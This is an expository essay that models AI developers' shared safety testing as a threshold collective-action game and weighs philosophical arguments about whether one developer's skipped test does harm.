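# Collective action among AI developers when harm arises only past a threshold of defections

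## The problem and the terms it needs

In a collective action problem, every member of a group would be better off if all cooperated, yet each has a reason not to. In some of these problems the harm grows a little with each member who doesn't cooperate, while in others there is no harm until enough members have stopped cooperating, and then it comes all at once. Researchers in AI governance have applied this theory to the companies that develop advanced AI, which compete on speed but share an interest in avoiding disasters.

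Suppose five developers have agreed to take part in a round of safety tests before they release their next models. Taking part takes staff time and delays the release. If one or two developers stay away, the others still catch the dangerous faults and no harm follows. If a third stays away, the tests miss a dangerous fault, and the resulting harm falls on all five, including the two that took part.

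In this example, a developer skips if it leaves out a shared safety test it was expected to take part in, and complies if it takes part. There are n = 5 developers, and the harm occurs once the number of skips reaches the critical number, T = 3. Each developer that skips saves s = 1, and every developer loses L = 4 if the harm occurs. A developer that complies therefore ends with 0 if there is no harm and −4 if there is, while a developer that skips ends with 1 or −3. With two skips, the five developers gain a total of 2. With three, they lose a total of 17, because they save 3 between them but lose 20 from the harm.

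Developers could share safety testing by running tests jointly and pooling the results, by testing each other's models, or by all submitting their models to the same outside evaluator. A developer would skip by withholding its results, refusing a rival access, or releasing a model that the evaluator has not seen. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) presents coordinated safety research as one way for the leading AI companies to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which model development outpaces safeguards. The example assumes that testing can lose two of five participants without damage, which may not be true of real arrangements.

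### Games, payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices available to each, and the payoff each receives under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number representing how good the outcome is for a player. A choice is dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative would, whatever the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, even if the outcome is bad for everyone.

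The best-known game of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried it on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In the version below, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to comply or skip. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

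| Prisoner's dilemma | B complies | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A skips | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B complies, A gets 5 by skipping and 4 by complying. If B skips, A gets 3 by skipping and 0 by complying. Skipping is therefore dominant for A, and by the same reasoning for B. Both skip and receive 3, although each would have received 4 if both had complied. A does not need to guess what B will do, and a sincere promise from B would not change A's best choice.

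If the payoff for skipping alone drops from 5 to 3 and everything else stays the same, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which a player does best to cooperate if the others cooperate and to defect if they do not. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B complies | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
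| A skips | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two equilibria, one in which both players comply and one in which both skip, and both players prefer the first. Doubt about each other can keep them from reaching it. A player who complies alone gets nothing, while skipping guarantees 3, so a player who has no idea what the other will do may reasonably skip. But a player who is confident enough that the other will comply has no incentive to skip.

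The five-developer example matches neither table exactly. A developer that expects all the others to comply still gains 1 by skipping, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But a developer that expects exactly two others to skip loses 3 if it also skips, and gets 0 if it complies.

### Public goods, with and without a threshold

Economists call a good public if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. National defence is the standard example, and clean air is another. Protection from a harm that would strike all five developers also fits the definition, because a developer that skipped the tests is as well protected as one that took them. This creates the free-rider problem, in which each developer wants the protection but would like the others to provide it.

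Public goods differ in how they respond to contributions. *Dilemma of Dilemmas*, a study of group size in public goods games, contrasts a potluck dinner, which gets better with every dish, with a new library, which gets built only if the fund-raising reaches a certain sum. A good like the potluck is linear if each contribution adds the same amount. In an example from the textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, four players can each put a dollar into a pot, the organiser doubles the pot, and all four share it equally. A player who puts in a dollar gets only 50 cents back from it. Each giver loses money but the group gains, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players.

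The running example would have this structure if the loss of 4 built up evenly, with each of the five possible skips reducing every developer's payoff by 0.8. A developer that skipped would gain 1 and lose 0.8, a net gain of 0.2 no matter how many others had skipped. Every developer would therefore skip, and each would end at −3.

A threshold public good is a benefit open to everyone that exists only if enough people contribute to it. In the example, protection exists as long as at least three of the five developers comply. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) compares linear and threshold public goods. In its linear game, played once, the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes. In its threshold game with equal players, two people hold 24 units each, and each receives a reward of 20 if their contributions total at least 24. If both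 give 12, each finishes with 32. A player who withdrew the 12 would lose the reward and finish with 24, so neither wants to withdraw. But if neither is giving, neither wants to start, because reaching the threshold alone would take all 24 units for a reward of 20.

A collective action problem with a threshold can still be a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry describes a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two neighbours, Bob and Sally. The station is a threshold good because it either exists or does not. If both pay, each gains 25. If only Bob pays, he bears the whole cost and loses 50, while Sally gains 100. That is a prisoner's dilemma. If instead each could pay only 75, with no refund if the project failed, Sally's refusal would prevent the station from being built and gain her nothing, so the game would be a stag hunt.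 The station's cost and value are the same in both versions, but one person's withdrawal prevents it from being built only in the second.

An actor is pivotal when its own choice decides whether the threshold is crossed. If 25 people support a proposal that needs 13 votes, and each finds voting a nuisance, each does better by staying at home unless exactly 12 of the others vote, because otherwise one more vote doesn't change the result. Similarly, a developer in the running example is pivotal only when exactly two of the other four skip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that when voters have very little idea how many others will turn out, the expected benefit of voting can be smaller than the nuisance at every level of turnout, which makes staying at home dominant again.

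### Responsible AI development as a collective action problem

The application to AI companies owes much to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI. They define responsible development as work that keeps the risk of harm acceptably low, including safety and security tests and a willingness to delay a release. Companies in most industries have reasons to do such work even without an agreement, since customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell and her coauthors expect these pressures to be weaker in AI because buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could exceed what any company could pay.

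Competition makes matters worse. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company can improve its chances by moving effort from safety to speed. This lowers its rivals' chances, which gives them a reason to do the same. Once all have done so, their chances of winning are roughly what they would have been anyway, but their systems are riskier. The pharmaceutical industry also rewards speed but has avoided this outcome, most plausibly because regulation, liability and market pressure have kept safety above a minimum level.

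Askell and colleagues use a looser definition of a collective action problem than the classic one. The philosopher Jon Elster, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, required that each individual do better by defecting whatever the others do, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues require only that each do better by defecting given what it expects the others to do. Their definition therefore also covers a stag hunt between distrustful players and a threshold game in which each developer believes its own defection will make no difference.

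They state the condition for cooperating in terms of a probability p, one company's confidence that the other will cooperate. Let a be its payoff when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it defects alone, and d when both defect. It is rational to cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Five factors favour cooperation, and each corresponds to one term. High trust means a higher p, and shared upside means a higher a. Low exposure means a higher b, because a company loses less when others don't reciprocate its cooperation. Low advantage means a lower c, because a company gains less by exploiting others' cooperation. Shared downside means a lower d.

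The two tables above show how unequal these factors can be. In the stag hunt, the condition becomes 4p > 3, so a developer should comply if it is more than 75 per cent confident that the other will. In the prisoner's dilemma, it becomes p > 1.5, which no probability satisfies, so trust alone is not enough. Something must first change the payoffs, such as a penalty that cuts the payoff for skipping alone from 5 to 3. This is why the authors regard the stag hunt as the easier problem. Any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the other way round.

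Trust can also work against cooperation in anti-coordination games, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. They discuss this only in footnotes. Suppose, in the prisoner's dilemma table, that one developer's compliance were nearly enough to keep both safe, so that complying alone paid 4 instead of 0. A developer would then comply only if p < 0.5, meaning that it expects the other to skip. Similarly, one of the five developers can skip without losing anything if it is sure the other four will comply.

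The argument's authors acknowledge its limits. It assumes that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they cite research in which late entrants often do better. It also assumes that companies care only about profit, which the authors call implausible and adopt as a worst case. It treats cooperation as a yes-or-no choice, when companies can invest more or less in safety and may neglect it unintentionally. The table describes a single encounter, whereas companies meet repeatedly and can reward or punish past conduct. This last simplification probably makes the outlook too gloomy, although very rapid progress in AI could leave little time for repeated encounters.

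Later writers have not agreed on a single game to model the problem. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma model to those who favour racing towards artificial general intelligence, and disputes it by arguing that racing is not in a racer's own interest given the risks. de Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, separates competitive races from coordination problems such as building common platforms, where private and collective interests mostly align. He also distinguishes outcomes that depend on one actor's effort from those that need contributions from many.

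Which game fits a race can depend on whether one looks at a single round or the whole race. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each in a round, against 1 each if both develop safely. A single round therefore poses no dilemma, since the unsafe choice is better for both. But unsafe rounds add to a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, and two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss. Once the risk exceeds about 13 per cent, mutual safety is the better outcome, even though the unsafe choice remains tempting in every round.

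Competition among developers does not by itself establish which problem they face. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that competitive pressure becomes a collective action problem only "under some conditions". The debate over pacing, which means slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up, has made the question practical. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models when profit-seeking firms would slow down in this way without government intervention. For shared safety tests, much depends on how one more developer's absence affects the protection that the others still provide. When does a threshold make cooperation easier than in a prisoner's dilemma, and do AI developers face such a threshold?

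## The threshold game among developers

The standard model of a threshold public good comes from Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984). Each member of a group makes either a fixed contribution or none, and all members value the good equally. In the basic version, contributors get nothing back if too few members contribute. Members choose at the same time, and they all know the size of the group, the size of the contribution and the number of contributors needed to provide the good.

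The safety-testing example is the same game, described in terms of those who don't contribute. A developer that complies contributes the saving s that it gives up. The good is protection from the harm. This protection is worth L to each developer and requires at least n − T + 1 of them to comply. Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2013), in *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*, also write the game with a loss when the good isn't provided, and note that this doesn't change how behaviour evolves in their model.

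A developer's payoff depends on its own choice and on how many of the other four skip.

| Others that skip | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from complying | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Payoff from skipping | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Gain from skipping | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |

A developer does better by skipping in every column except the one for two skips, where it is pivotal. In general, a developer is pivotal when exactly T − 1 others skip.

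### Which developers skip

Suppose L is greater than s, since otherwise no developer would comply even if its test alone prevented the harm. To find the equilibria, we can check for each possible number of skips whether any developer would want to change its choice.

If all five developers comply, each gets 0 but could get 1 by skipping, so full compliance is not an equilibrium. If one skips, any of the other four could also raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by skipping. Two skips is an equilibrium, because a developer that skips would fall from 1 to 0 by complying, and one that complies would fall from 0 to −3 by skipping. If three skip, each of them could rise from −3 to 0 by complying, because that would bring the number back to two. If four skip, the one that complies gets −4 and would get −3 by skipping. Five skips is also an equilibrium, because each developer gets −3 and would get −4 by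 complying alone.

By the same reasoning, whenever L exceeds s, any outcome in which exactly T − 1 developers skip is an equilibrium. The outcome in which all developers skip is also an equilibrium if T is below n, but not if T equals n, because any single developer could then prevent the harm. The example therefore has ten equilibria in which two developers skip, one for each possible pair, and one in which all five skip.

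The developers gain a total of 2 in each of the first ten equilibria and lose a total of 15 in the last. No outcome has a higher total than 2, and Palfrey and Rosenthal find more generally that it is an equilibrium for the efficient number of players to contribute. In this respect, a threshold makes cooperation easier than it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Once three developers know that only the other two will skip, they have enough reason to comply without a penalty.

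The three developers that comply give up 3 between them, while all five are protected. The three cannot easily object, because a developer that skipped in protest would bring the harm on itself. Still, they are no worse off than under full compliance, where they would also have ended with 0. In the model, the tests that the other two skip would have prevented nothing. This depends on everyone knowing T exactly. If they did not, a fourth or fifth test could well be worth running.

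Each of the five would prefer to be one of the two that skip. The political scientists Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward discussed such contests in *Chickens, Whales, and Lumpy Goods* (1982), which questioned whether the prisoner's dilemma is the right model for public goods in general. Many public goods are lumpy, meaning that they come in large units or not at all. A lake or a fishery, for example, can often withstand exploitation up to a critical level, beyond which its value collapses. Taylor and Ward argued that such cases can resemble the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

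In chicken, the player who commits first has an advantage. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other with no good option except to swerve. A developer could do something similar by announcing an early release date, or by disbanding the team that runs the shared tests, so that the others have to do the testing. But if three developers do this at once, the harm occurs, even though each would have complied if it had known about the other two.

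### From a stag hunt to a volunteer's dilemma

T determines how much of a contest the game is. If T = 1, a single skip causes the harm, so no developer can skip safely. The two equilibria are full compliance and universal skipping, and the game is a five-player stag hunt in which each developer needs assurance that the others will comply.

Conitzer (2026) analyses a two-player game of this type in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*. Two parties each decide whether to start a process in which an AI system designs a better successor, which then does the same, and so on. A party gains 1 by starting, but the process carries an expected damage of r for both. Suppose that r is 1.5 and that a second process adds no further damage. If neither party starts, both get 0. If one starts, it gets −0.5 and the other gets −1.5. If both start, each gets −0.5. A party that expects the other to start therefore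 does better by starting too, although both would prefer that neither did.

The result depends on the assumption that a second process adds no risk. If the risks add up instead and r is 0.75, a party that starts alone gets 0.25, but if both start, each gets −0.5, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With r at 0.25, both gain by starting. With r at 1.5, a party loses by starting no matter what the other does, so there is no dilemma. Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies between the two assumptions. He also finds it strange that anyone would end up in the bad equilibrium of the stag hunt, since doing nothing seems to be the natural default. He compares the parties to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Each might keep lighting candles because the other does, but they most likely got into that position through a habit formed when the candles were much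 smaller.

At the other extreme, T = n, and one complying developer is enough to protect everyone. This is the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann named in 1985. Chen and colleagues give two examples: getting up at night for a crying baby, and an animal drawing attention to itself by warning its group of a predator. With five developers there are five equilibria, and in each, one developer complies and four skip. A developer that complies is certain to prevent the harm, so it needs no assurance about the others. The developers only have to settle which of them will comply.

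For values of T in between, both problems occur in the same game. The table shows the payoffs to two of the five developers, A and B, in the original example with T = 3, for each number of skips among the other three. A's payoff is listed first.

| Skips among the other three | A and B comply | Only A skips | A and B skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −3, −3 |
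| 2 | 0, 0 | −3, −4 | −3, −3 |
| 3 | −4, −4 | −3, −4 | −3, −3 |

If one of the others skips, one more developer can skip without causing harm, and A and B are in a game much like chicken. It is milder than the usual version because the one that complies loses nothing when the other skips. If two of the others skip, any further skip causes harm, and A and B face a stag hunt. If none or all of the others skip, both A and B should skip. A developer that is unsure about its rivals may therefore not know which game it is in. This matters because a show of determination to skip helps a developer win at chicken but destroys the trust that both players need in a stag hunt.

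### When nobody knows who will skip

The equilibria with two skips require the developers to know which two will skip. If the developers are all alike and cannot settle this, a symmetric equilibrium, in which they all use the same strategy, may be more realistic. Universal skipping is one such equilibrium. In others, each developer skips with some probability q. This can mean that developers choose at random, but q can also represent how likely rivals think a developer is to skip when the choice depends on budgets and deadlines they cannot see.

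A developer will leave its choice to chance only if skipping and complying pay equally well on average. Skipping gains it s for certain, and costs it L if it turns out to be pivotal. The two balance when

s = L × C(n − 1, T − 1) × q^(T − 1) × (1 − q)^(n − T).

Here C(n − 1, T − 1) is the number of ways to choose T − 1 developers from the other n − 1. The two factors after it give the probability that those particular developers skip and the rest comply. Everything to the right of L is therefore the probability that exactly T − 1 others skip.

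In the example, the equation becomes 1 = 4 × 6 × q² × (1 − q)², with solutions q ≈ 0.29 and q ≈ 0.71. At either value, a developer has a one-in-four chance of being pivotal, so its expected loss from skipping is 1, the same as its saving. Three or more developers skip in about 14 per cent of cases in the first equilibrium and about 86 per cent in the second.

Even in the better of these equilibria, exactly two developers skip in only 30 per cent of cases, and fewer than two skip in 56 per cent. Each developer's expected payoff is about −0.29, less than the 0 it would get if all complied. In the worse equilibrium it is about −2.7. Nöldeke and Peña (2020) point out in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* that the worse equilibrium is also unstable. If developers skip slightly more often than 71 per cent of the time, each becomes less likely to be pivotal, which makes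 skipping more attractive.

For some payoffs the equation has no solution. The probability that a developer is pivotal is highest at q = (T − 1)/(n − 1). In the example, this maximum is 0.375, at q = 0.5. If s/L is greater than the maximum, a developer gains on average by skipping at every value of q, so universal skipping is the only symmetric equilibrium. With a saving of 1, this happens once L falls below about 2.67. As long as L stays above 1, protection is still worth more to each developer than its own test costs, and the equilibria with exactly two skips still exist, since they require only that L exceed s. Developers that can agree on who skips may therefore be safe in situations where they would otherwise all skip.

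(For this critical ratio, Chen and colleagues give a formula that would yield 0.5 in the example. It appears to be a slip. Their expression is the rate of compliance at which a developer is most likely to be pivotal, and not the probability itself.)

The same calculation for other values of T, with s/L still at 0.25, gives the following results. Where there are several symmetric equilibria, the table shows the best one.

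| T | Pure equilibria | Chance that each skips, best symmetric equilibrium | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None skip, or all skip | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | One skips, or all skip | 8% | 5% |
| 3 | Two skip, or all skip | 29% | 14% |
| 4 | Three skip, or all skip | 50% | 19% |
| 5 | Four skip | 71% | 18% |

Among developers that cannot coordinate, a testing arrangement that tolerates more skips is mostly no safer, because they respond by skipping more often. However, the figures are for the best case. At T = 1, the developers could just as well be stuck in an equilibrium where every developer skips and harm is certain. That equilibrium does not exist at T = 5. A low threshold is therefore safe if developers trust each other and very dangerous if they do not, while a high threshold leaves a moderate risk either way.

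### Refunds and rewards

Palfrey and Rosenthal also study a version in which contributors get their money back if the public good is not provided. In the developers' case, those that complied would recover s whenever the harm occurs. A company cannot recover lost months, but a promise that takes effect only once enough others have joined would work in a similar way. The refund removes the risk of testing in vain, but a developer can still free-ride on others' tests.

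With a refund, complying costs s only if the protection holds. Nöldeke and Peña give the resulting condition for a symmetric equilibrium, which in the terms used here is

L × P(exactly T − 1 others skip) = s × P(at most T − 1 others skip).

In the example, the refund lowers q from 0.29 to about 0.27 and the chance of harm from about 14 to 13 per cent. This improvement is small. The refund matters more because it removes the unstable equilibrium at 0.71 and ensures that an equilibrium with some compliance exists whenever s is below L. At s/L = 0.4, for instance, each developer skips with a probability of about 0.38, whereas all would skip without the refund.

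This fits Palfrey and Rosenthal's general finding that every mixed equilibrium without a refund has a corresponding one with a refund and more expected contributors. They also find that a refund keeps all the old pure equilibria and can add new ones. In the example, the new ones are those in which four developers skip and one complies. The one that complies gets its cost back, so it has no reason to switch, and none of the other four could prevent the harm by complying alone. Universal skipping also remains an equilibrium, but only because a developer that switched to complying would gain nothing, whereas without the refund it would lose 1.

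Chen and colleagues consider a reward that the contributors share. A developer that complied while all others skipped would collect the whole reward, so it would gain by complying if the total exceeded s. In the example, a total of 1.5 would attract one developer but not a second, which would receive only 0.75, and the harm would still occur. A total of slightly more than 2 would attract two, and a third would then comply, mainly because it would be pivotal. In their model of a large population, too, small rewards sustain only a small share of volunteers, and the defection trap disappears for good once the reward passes a critical level.

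### Larger groups

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that larger groups are worse at furthering their common interests. Nöldeke and Peña test this claim in Palfrey and Rosenthal's game by adding members while keeping the number of required contributors the same. They prove that it holds for the best symmetric equilibrium whenever more than one contributor is required. As the group grows, each member is less likely to contribute and has a lower expected payoff, and the group is less likely to provide the good.

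The last of these results was in doubt, because a larger group also has more potential contributors. Hindriks and Pancs had concluded in 2002 that a larger group could have either a higher or a lower chance of success. Nöldeke and Peña show that in the best symmetric equilibrium, each member's greater reluctance to contribute always outweighs the effect of having more members, though in the unstable equilibrium it may not. If at least three developers must comply regardless of group size, and s/L is 0.25, the chance of harm is about 6 per cent with four developers, 14 per cent with five, 21 per cent with six and 34 per cent with ten. It approaches 51 per cent as the number of developers grows.

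The volunteer's dilemma has the same pattern. As *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarises, with more players, each is less likely to volunteer, and it is also less likely that anyone does. At s/L = 0.25, harm occurs in about 6 per cent of cases with two developers and 18 per cent with five, and the figure approaches 25 per cent as the number of developers grows. However, each developer's expected payoff is 0 at every group size, because complying always prevents the harm and yields 0, and skipping has the same expected payoff in equilibrium.

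Palfrey and Rosenthal observed that mixed equilibria "disappear" as the number of players grows. Nöldeke and Peña make this more precise. If the cost is low enough, each member's probability of contributing tends to zero, but the number of members grows fast enough to keep the chance of success above zero. If the cost is higher, the equilibrium exists only up to a certain group size. In one of their examples, where the good takes six contributors and contributing costs a fifth of the benefit, it exists in groups of up to 22, and in any larger group nobody contributes. If the requirement grows in proportion to the group, there is always such a limit. If three-fifths of developers always had to comply, again with s/L at 0.25, the equilibrium would exist with five or ten developers but not with fifteen.

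These results apply to AI developers only if a newcomer leaves the number of necessary testers unchanged or raises it in proportion, which may not be the case. If three skips cause the harm regardless of how many developers there are, each newcomer adds one to the number of necessary testers. The chance of harm in the best symmetric equilibrium then rises only slightly, from about 14 per cent with five developers to 15 per cent with six and 16 per cent with ten. Most of the increase in risk in the earlier figures therefore comes from the additional skips that can occur in a larger group without causing harm, not from the group's size itself.

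Differences between members can also help. In Battaglini and Palfrey's *Organizing for Collective Action* (2024), contributing places a private burden on each member, which for some is close to zero. A large group therefore has many members who need little inducement to contribute. If the number of contributors required grows more slowly than n^(2/3), where n is the group size, the chance of success tends to one as the group grows. If it grows faster, members who act independently never succeed once the group passes a certain size. In a group of 1,000, n^(2/3) is 100. These results concern large groups, and there are only a handful of AI developers, so the paper is probably more useful to them for its account of what an organisation can do without the power to force or pay anyone.

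Battaglini and Palfrey propose that the organisation first ask each member whether it is willing to contribute. If too few are, it asks nobody to act, so no one acts in vain. If more than enough are willing, it draws the required number by lot and excuses the rest. Among the five developers, it would ask three to test. Each would know that exactly two others had been asked and that the harm would occur if it refused, so it would have good reason to agree. A developer can still free-ride by declaring itself unwilling at the start, so the scheme cannot guarantee success. But it settles who may skip before anyone does, and when enough developers are willing, it never leads to so many skips that the harm occurs.

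## Whether a skip that probably changes nothing is harmless

In the equilibria with two skips, the harm never occurs, so neither developer that skipped has made anyone worse off. A developer might go further and argue that it may skip whenever its skip is unlikely to matter. This argument assumes that an act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been. It also assumes that a single skip makes no difference to whether the harm occurs.

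Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, calls this the inefficacy argument. Its conclusion concerns only reasons based on the outcome. The five developers' agreement to take part in the tests may give each developer a reason to comply, even if the tests would work just as well without its participation. The dispute is over whether the danger of harm also gives them a reason.

The argument is most troubling for consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) describes thousands of factories that each release too little poison to affect anyone's health but together make many people ill. A consequentialist would call this result bad, yet seems unable to condemn any one factory.

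### Glover's bandits and Parfit's torturers

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's bowl. The next week, the bandits doubt whether this was right, so each instead takes one of the hundred baked beans in every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone's lunch.

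Glover concluded that harm is divisible, so if it takes a hundred acts to make a noticeable difference, each act does a hundredth of the harm. He applied this only to harms that come in degrees, where the threshold is only the point at which people notice the harm. An election has a different kind of threshold, because a candidate who falls one vote short loses outright and votes beyond the number needed to win don't change the result.

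Derek Parfit developed Glover's idea in chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his Harmless Torturers example, retold in the New Statesman (2025), a torturer first puts a victim in agony by turning a dial from one to 1,000. In the variation, there are a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, and each torturer turns every victim's dial by one step. The victims end up in the same agony, though no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

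Parfit lists five mistakes about the effects of such acts. One is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group brings about. Kagan gives an example in which five people save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. Any one of them could have left to save one other person, and the 25 would still have survived. Crediting each member with five lives makes staying seem better than leaving, even though leaving would have saved one more life. Another mistake is to look only at what an act does by itself and ignore what it does together with other people's acts. The remaining three are to ignore small chances, small effects and effects that nobody can perceive.

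### Three positions a developer may be in

If the public also lost 100 from the harm, the total loss would be 120, including the 4 lost by each of the five developers. The amount a skip adds to this loss depends on how many others skip and on whether there is a threshold at all.

If a developer knows that at most one other will skip, its skip does no harm. It leaves society better off by 1, because the test would have cost 1 and prevented nothing.

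If three or four others are certain to skip, the developer's skip again saves 1 and makes no difference to the harm. But this time the harm occurs, and the developer is one of those whose skips caused it.

If the harm has no threshold and builds up evenly over the five possible skips, each skip causes a loss of 4 to the developers in total and 20 to the public, so every skip does harm. Spread over millions of people, a loss of 20 might be too small for anyone to notice, but the same is true of each torturer's effect on each victim in Parfit's Harmless Torturers example.

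In practice a developer may not know how many others will skip. It then has to weigh the chance that it is pivotal.

### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan answers the inefficacy argument by arguing that an act that probably makes no difference can still do more harm than good on average. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases don't change how many chickens suffer on farms. But a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a one-in-25 chance of causing an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more suffers.

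Whether a customer's purchase makes a difference depends on the total number of purchases, not on the customer's place in the queue. Kagan at first writes as if only the 25th customer made a difference, but he then corrects this. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken, any one of them could have prevented the order by staying away. If 67 people do, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have done the same if any one of them had bought nothing, even the 50th customer, whose purchase set off the second order. Likewise, if exactly three developers skip, each could have prevented the whole harm, and the last to announce its decision is no more pivotal than the others. If four skip, none of them could have prevented it alone.

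The same calculation applies to a skip. Suppose a developer has a 25 per cent chance of being pivotal, as in the mixed equilibria described earlier. Its skip then does an expected harm of 0.25 × 120 = 30 and saves 1. In three cases out of four, the skip does no harm. Kagan recognises that most such acts have good results, so he says that consequentialists "condemn" them rather than that they are wrong.

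He also gives a general version. If n people act, one of them triggers a harm B, and together they gain g, then each act has an expected harm of B/n and a gain of g/n. So if the acts together do more harm than good, each does so on average. With five skips, B is 120 and g is 5, so each skip has an expected harm of 24 and a gain of 1. Each skip would also do a harm of 24 if the loss built up evenly. A one-in-five chance of triggering the harm is correct if, for example, the developer thinks that any number of skips among the other four, from none to all, is equally likely. If it expects something else of its rivals, the chance may be higher or lower.

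This reply needs an act that triggers the harm, and the case of the Harmless Torturers seems to have none. Kagan argues that there must be one. Suppose a victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches, and no single switch ever changes how he feels. With no switches on, he says he is in no pain. With one on he must say the same, since he feels the same, and so on up to a thousand. But with a thousand switches on he is in agony and says so. At least one switch must therefore change how he feels, even if it only makes him slightly more hesitant to say he is in no pain. Kagan concludes that every collective harm of this type has triggers, whether a few large ones or many small ones.

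### Blurred thresholds

Julia Nefsky questioned this in a 2011 reply to Kagan. Her objection draws on the problem of vague terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) illustrates with a heap of wheat. Adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. If the boundary of harm is similarly blurred, there may be no particular act that turns a harmless situation into a harmful one, in which case it makes no sense to say that a skip has a small chance of being that act.

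The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that such cases are misdescribed. He argues that either many of the acts make a very small difference each or a few make a large one, and that the expected harm is about the same either way. In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Gunnemyr finds serious gaps in Kagan's argument but defends its conclusion. He argues that the best theories of vagueness all imply a threshold. On one theory, a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it is. On another, the boundary can acceptably be drawn in many places, but wherever it is drawn, some grain crosses it.

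Nefsky's objection seems to matter less for safety testing than for pain, because it is fairly definite whether a model with a dangerous fault causes a disaster. The number of skipped tests that would let the fault through may depend on luck, such as which developer would have run which test. But a threshold still exists even if chance determines where it lies.

### Slack

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, accepts for the sake of argument that there are thresholds, but denies that a person's chance of reaching one is close to 1/n. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the following month. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that the number of other buyers will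 not be exactly 18,000. The chance that one purchase triggers the larger print run is far below one in 5,000, so the expected effect of a purchase is far less than one extra T-shirt.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains are similar. Shops and wholesalers reliably have some meat left over, which absorbs small changes in demand before they reach the farm. Even if a purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly change their herd sizes, which depend more on feed, land and their own finances. He argues that when the chance of making a difference shrinks, the difference often doesn't grow in proportion to make up for it. Nefsky later used his point in a survey of the debate. Chappell reports in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that Nefsky thinks an individual has either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny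 one.

Budolfson seems right that there is no general proof that an act's expected effect equals the average effect. Suppose each of the other four developers skips with a probability of 2 per cent, independently of the rest. The chance that exactly two of them skip is about 0.2 per cent, so the expected harm of a skip by the fifth developer is about 0.28. That is less than the 1 that the developer saves, although the average harm per skip is 24 if all five skip.

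But a buffer alone doesn't make an act safe. Kagan's butcher could keep five spare chickens so that he never runs out, and every 25th sale would still lead to an order. Richard's customers can ignore the threshold because they know where it is and how far below it sales will be. A developer would likewise need to know T and how many of its rivals will defect. With only four rivals, a few changes of plan could also use up the whole buffer, whereas Richard's sales would have to rise by thousands to reach his threshold.

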